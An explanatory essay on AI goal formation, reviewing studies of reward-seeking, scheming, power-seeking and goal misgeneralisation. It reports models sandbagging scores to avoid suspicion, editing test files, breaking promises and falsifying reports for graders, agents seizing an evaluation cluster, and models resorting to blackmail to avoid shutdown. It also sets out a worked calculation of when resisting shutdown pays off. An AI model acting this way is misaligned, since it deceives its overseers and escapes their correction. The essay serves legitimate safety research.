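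Real models have done similar things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple heuristic of using any answers it finds would not explain this. The model seems to have predicted how people would react, although it could also have learned the trick from stories about cheats.

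Researchers found that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, internally represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. When they steered the model's activity against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model was therefore using information about the grader. It might have used this information to predict its score, or the information might have triggered learned habits.

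### The argument from planning to power

The worry that planners will seek power starts with people wanting AI systems to do long, hard tasks. Narrow heuristics tend to fail when such tasks bring unforeseen obstacles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that people can reason through a task they have never done before, often with decent results on the first attempt. AI systems that match people on varied tasks will need a similar ability, so developers who train for such tasks should expect to get planners.

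A planner with a fixed goal will often rate plans highly if they acquire money, computing power or access to other systems, because these help with almost any goal. It will often also favour plans that prevent its shutdown or its retraining towards a different goal, since either would interfere with almost any goal. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals because agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt them.

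For example, suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal, and extra computers would raise this to 70%. If there is also a 10% chance that its developers will switch it off first, its chance of success with the extra computers falls to 63%. Preventing the shutdown would then add 7 percentage points. But an incentive doesn't always lead to action. If an attempt to prevent the shutdown had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the agent no chance of success, its overall chance would be 0.8 × 70% = 56%, and it would do better to accept the risk of being switched off. The goal's time horizon also matters, because an agent that only wants to finish today's task has little reason to acquire resources for next year.

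Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano cites an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted AI takeover would look almost the same, except that the agents would also treat people as obstacles and try to gain full control. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

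Critics can reply that an agent with contextual values may never have one fixed goal to protect. An aversion to deceiving people might lead it to reject a plan for avoiding shutdown, even if the plan would serve its other values. But Carlsmith points out that people have messy values like these and still seek power. Resources help with many different values, so many influences can support the same plan. For example, if eight influences each favor a plan for gaining resources with a weight of 0.5, and an aversion to deception opposes it with a weight of 3, the plan wins by 4 to 3. Contextual values therefore make power-seeking less certain, to a degree that depends on how strong the opposing influences are and whether they are active when the agent chooses.

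Another reply is that focusing on planners overlooks the harm heuristics can do. An agent that has learned that tasks go more smoothly with broad access might collect passwords whenever it sees them, without any plan to use them. The two kinds of agent differ mainly in how they respond when people try to stop them. If administrators cancel the passwords, a planner that needs them will look for another way in, while an agent driven by heuristics will continue only if the new situation activates another heuristic. Harm from heuristics should be easier to contain once someone notices it, but thousands of copies of an agent could make the same mistake before then.

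### Does a schemer need a clean goal?

A scheming model behaves well in training because it calculates that this will help it gain power later. Carlsmith considers whether such a model would need "clean" goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, such as the world model and the capacity to reason. Training could then change the goal without changing the machinery. In a "messy" agent, goals are mixed up with beliefs, skills and habits. For example, someone might not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then take one without deciding to.

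Carlsmith places people somewhere between clean and messy agents, and expects AI systems of roughly human ability to remain partly messy because heuristics are often more efficient in familiar work such as trading bonds. Messiness may make scheming less likely, though it doesn't remove the general worry about power-seeking. In a clean agent, a small change to the goal could immediately produce a competent schemer, because the agent would apply all its existing abilities to the new goal. In a messy agent, training might have to change many heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention before scheming became useful.

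A pure schemer also has to be ready to abandon its good behaviour, because it helps users only while it calculates that helping is useful. A model trained to help users could earn much of its reward through local habits, without this calculation. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to its opponents, but it would need to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power.

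A messy schemer might perform worse, too. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply loves the work. Bob will probably do the job less well, because his compassion will distract him and make him hesitate. But spies often work effectively for governments they despise.

Carlsmith argues tentatively for a cleaner split, and the argument applies best to pure schemers. A mixed agent could be honest by habit in most of its work and still plan to conceal one important fact. Varied, day-long tasks also already require flexible reasoning, so the gap between ordinary work and scheming is probably smaller for an agent that completes them than for AlphaStar.

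### Goals that agents learn in mazes

The maze solver that headed for the corner instead of the cheese showed goal misgeneralisation. In another example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. It might have planned a route to the right-hand end of the level, or it might just have learned a tendency to move right, so the mistake fits all three accounts.

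Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history affects the goals it pursues. They trained 12 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes that changed every time. They then trained copies of each agent to find one of eight objects in a second stage, giving 108 agents in total. To test the agents, they put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. There were 276 pairs, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen, and 100 runs for each pair.

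To test whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent. They turned the scores into probabilities using the same choice formula as in the two corridors, with β set to 1. If object A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the data, then correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

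Shape generally affected the choices more than colour did. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second one. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. This would happen under a simplified learning rule in which training moves the combined value of "red" and "diamond" towards 1 and divides the change equally between them. An agent that starts from zero ends up with 0.5 for each. If earlier training has raised "red" to 0.8, only 0.2 is left to learn, so "red" rises to 0.9 and "diamond" to 0.1. Brown and Young's own model, which tracks a few hidden values through simulated training, predicted the agents' choices well.

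A one-goal planner with a fixed score for each object would be as consistent as these agents were, but so would a voting agent whose pulls towards each shape and colour added up. The consistency is mild evidence against strongly contextual values, although the tests changed only the objects and the layout of the maze. The survival of early values suggests that new training doesn't simply replace an agent's goal. However, the second stage of training often gave the agent no reason to unlearn its first goal, because the maze contained nothing from that goal.

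### Reward-seeking in language models

A language model trying to get a high score will behave like one trying to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

Researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents contained no examples of models acting on these preferences, so the copies had none to imitate. The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants it too.

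The researchers applied this method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to complete the task. It broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
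|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding tests, later copies also sided more with the grader on neutral matters such as which quotation marks to use. There was much less change when the conflict was between the leadership, users and EU law.

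These results count against a fixed habit such as "always finish the task", because the late copy changed its behaviour in response to information that had never led to reward. But a broader heuristic such as "do what the grader is known to like" could explain them. So could a one-goal planner that seeks reward, or a contextual planner with an influence that is active only on tasks resembling its training. Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking may depend on context. In one transcript, the late copy reasoned that if it behaved honestly, the tests would fail and the grader would mark it down, so it made the promise and then broke it. That looks like planning, but the researchers chose the transcript as a clear example, and written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does.

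They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by changing the test files. If the models had learned only a narrow heuristic for editing tests, their choice between two ways of writing a loop should not depend on which one the grader preferred. But learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. At least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned a general tendency to please graders as well as a particular way to cheat.

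The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short tasks, so it may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Negative results with this method are hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before they got reliable results. The Olmo models may not be reward-seekers, or they may not have absorbed the new beliefs well enough to act on them.

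### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Suppose an agent is trained on 1,000 successful attempts at various tasks. If all the attempts take place in one environment, training can reinforce a heuristic specific to that environment up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each environment's heuristic only ten times. But it can still reinforce a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and providing it, up to 1,000 times. This assumes that what the agent learns about the strategy in one environment carries over to the others.

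*Physics of RL* finds that, in a mathematical toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor.

Other researchers are trying to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If selection is the only thing that changes a trait, the equation is:

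change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a task four times. It thinks about the grader in two attempts, and both succeed. It doesn't in the other two, and only one succeeds. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.125, and the average reward is 0.75, so the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader should rise by about 0.17, from one half to two thirds, which is also its share of the successful attempts.

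*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on features of a language model's internal activity while the model learned to solve math problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less active, and the equation accurately described the changes. The equation would apply equally well to a heuristic, a shard or a habit of planning, so it can help predict which traits will spread, but it can't tell us which account is right.

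*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training on a mix of environments can produce either generalists or agents with different policies for different conditions. The outcome depends partly on how easily the agent can tell the environments apart. If graded coding tasks are easy to recognise, for example, a model might learn to seek reward there and behave differently elsewhere. Training could also favour general aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training extremely well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

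### How far alignment training carries over

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model can behave worse on graded tasks than on ungraded ones. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated in many other graded tasks. But it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

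This fits a contextual planner well, because the model responded differently to the same request depending on whether a grader was present. It also fits a voting agent that treats a visible grader as a cue for bad behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers could make the model believe that the grader rewards refusals. An agent that predicts its score should then refuse, while one that only reacts to the grader's presence should keep complying. A one-goal planner that pursues high scores could behave like Hacker Opus in graded tasks, but that goal would not explain why the model refuses harmful requests when nobody is grading it.

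The effects of other training have spread much more widely. In 2025, Evans and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. OpenAI researchers then tried to spread good behaviour in the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, they mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and fairness into a model's reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and cheating.

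Narrow heuristics tied to medical words could not explain this result. It fits either kind of planner if training changed what the model values, but it also fits a broad heuristic such as "answer as an honest adviser would". The benchmarks show where the model behaved well, but not whether it chose that behaviour for its consequences.

How training generalises can also depend on what a model learned beforehand. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They started with two identical models and trained one on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then trained both models to express those preferences. The first model became more pro-American on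 policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

Simple associations are not enough to explain the difference, because the method did not work when the documents mentioned the values and the behaviour together without using one to explain the other. The models apparently learned something about the reasons for the preferences. They might use those reasons to judge predicted outcomes, or might have learned a general rule from them, such as "favour affordable things".

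Li's team also tested models in scenarios where an AI agent learns it is about to be shut down and could use blackmail or steal data to prevent this. Training on explanations of the intended values before the usual training reduced harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Without this step, the models often justified harmful actions by citing self-preservation or urgency. They might have worked out that a shutdown would defeat their goals, or imitated stories about AI systems that resist being switched off. The researchers have not tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which might reward other behaviour.

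### Forecasting and testing under each account

Forecasters can make some predictions without choosing an account. In the behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, a motivation is just a way to describe and predict what an AI does. A motivation could be as small as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one. The forecaster asks which patterns of thought lead to behaviour that training reinforces, and how likely each pattern was to begin with. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in similar terms. But when several patterns fit the training equally well, forecasters can't predict what the agent will do in a new situation without a view about which pattern it has and how that pattern works.

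If the agent is a one-goal planner, a forecaster should work out which goals fit its past behaviour, then ask how a capable agent would pursue each one with the means it now has. Evaluators should look for situations where those goals conflict. For the coding agent, one convincing choice between passing the tests and delivering working software is better evidence of its goal than many tasks in which the same actions achieve both. Evaluators who block one way of cheating should also check whether the agent finds another.

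Good past behavior is weak evidence of how a planner will act in new situations if it knew it was being tested. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When prompts stated that the grader and the user wanted different things, Højmark and colleagues saw models treat the conflict as a test and choose the side they thought the evaluator wanted. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

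For a contextual planner, the variety of test situations matters most. Evaluators should run the same task with and without a visible grader, with and without a person in the conversation, and at different points in a long job. They should report the results separately, because the average rate of misbehavior can be low even if the agent nearly always misbehaves in one context. Suppose a dangerous influence is active in one context out of 500. A test of 100 randomly chosen contexts has an 82% chance of missing every such context, and evaluators would need about 1,500 contexts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Forecasters should therefore find out where people will use the agent and be cautious about applying test results to untested settings.

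A forecaster can predict what a voting agent will do by finding training tasks that look similar to the new one and assuming the agent will do what worked there. Evaluators can find out which cues matter by changing file names, wording and layout while keeping the consequences the same. If developers use more training to correct a mistake, they should test for the mistake again with different cues, because the agent may have learned to avoid it only in the form it saw. Simple restrictions should work better on a voting agent than on a planner, because a voting agent won't deliberately look for a way around them. Locking the test file would probably be enough for the voting agent that rewrote its tests.
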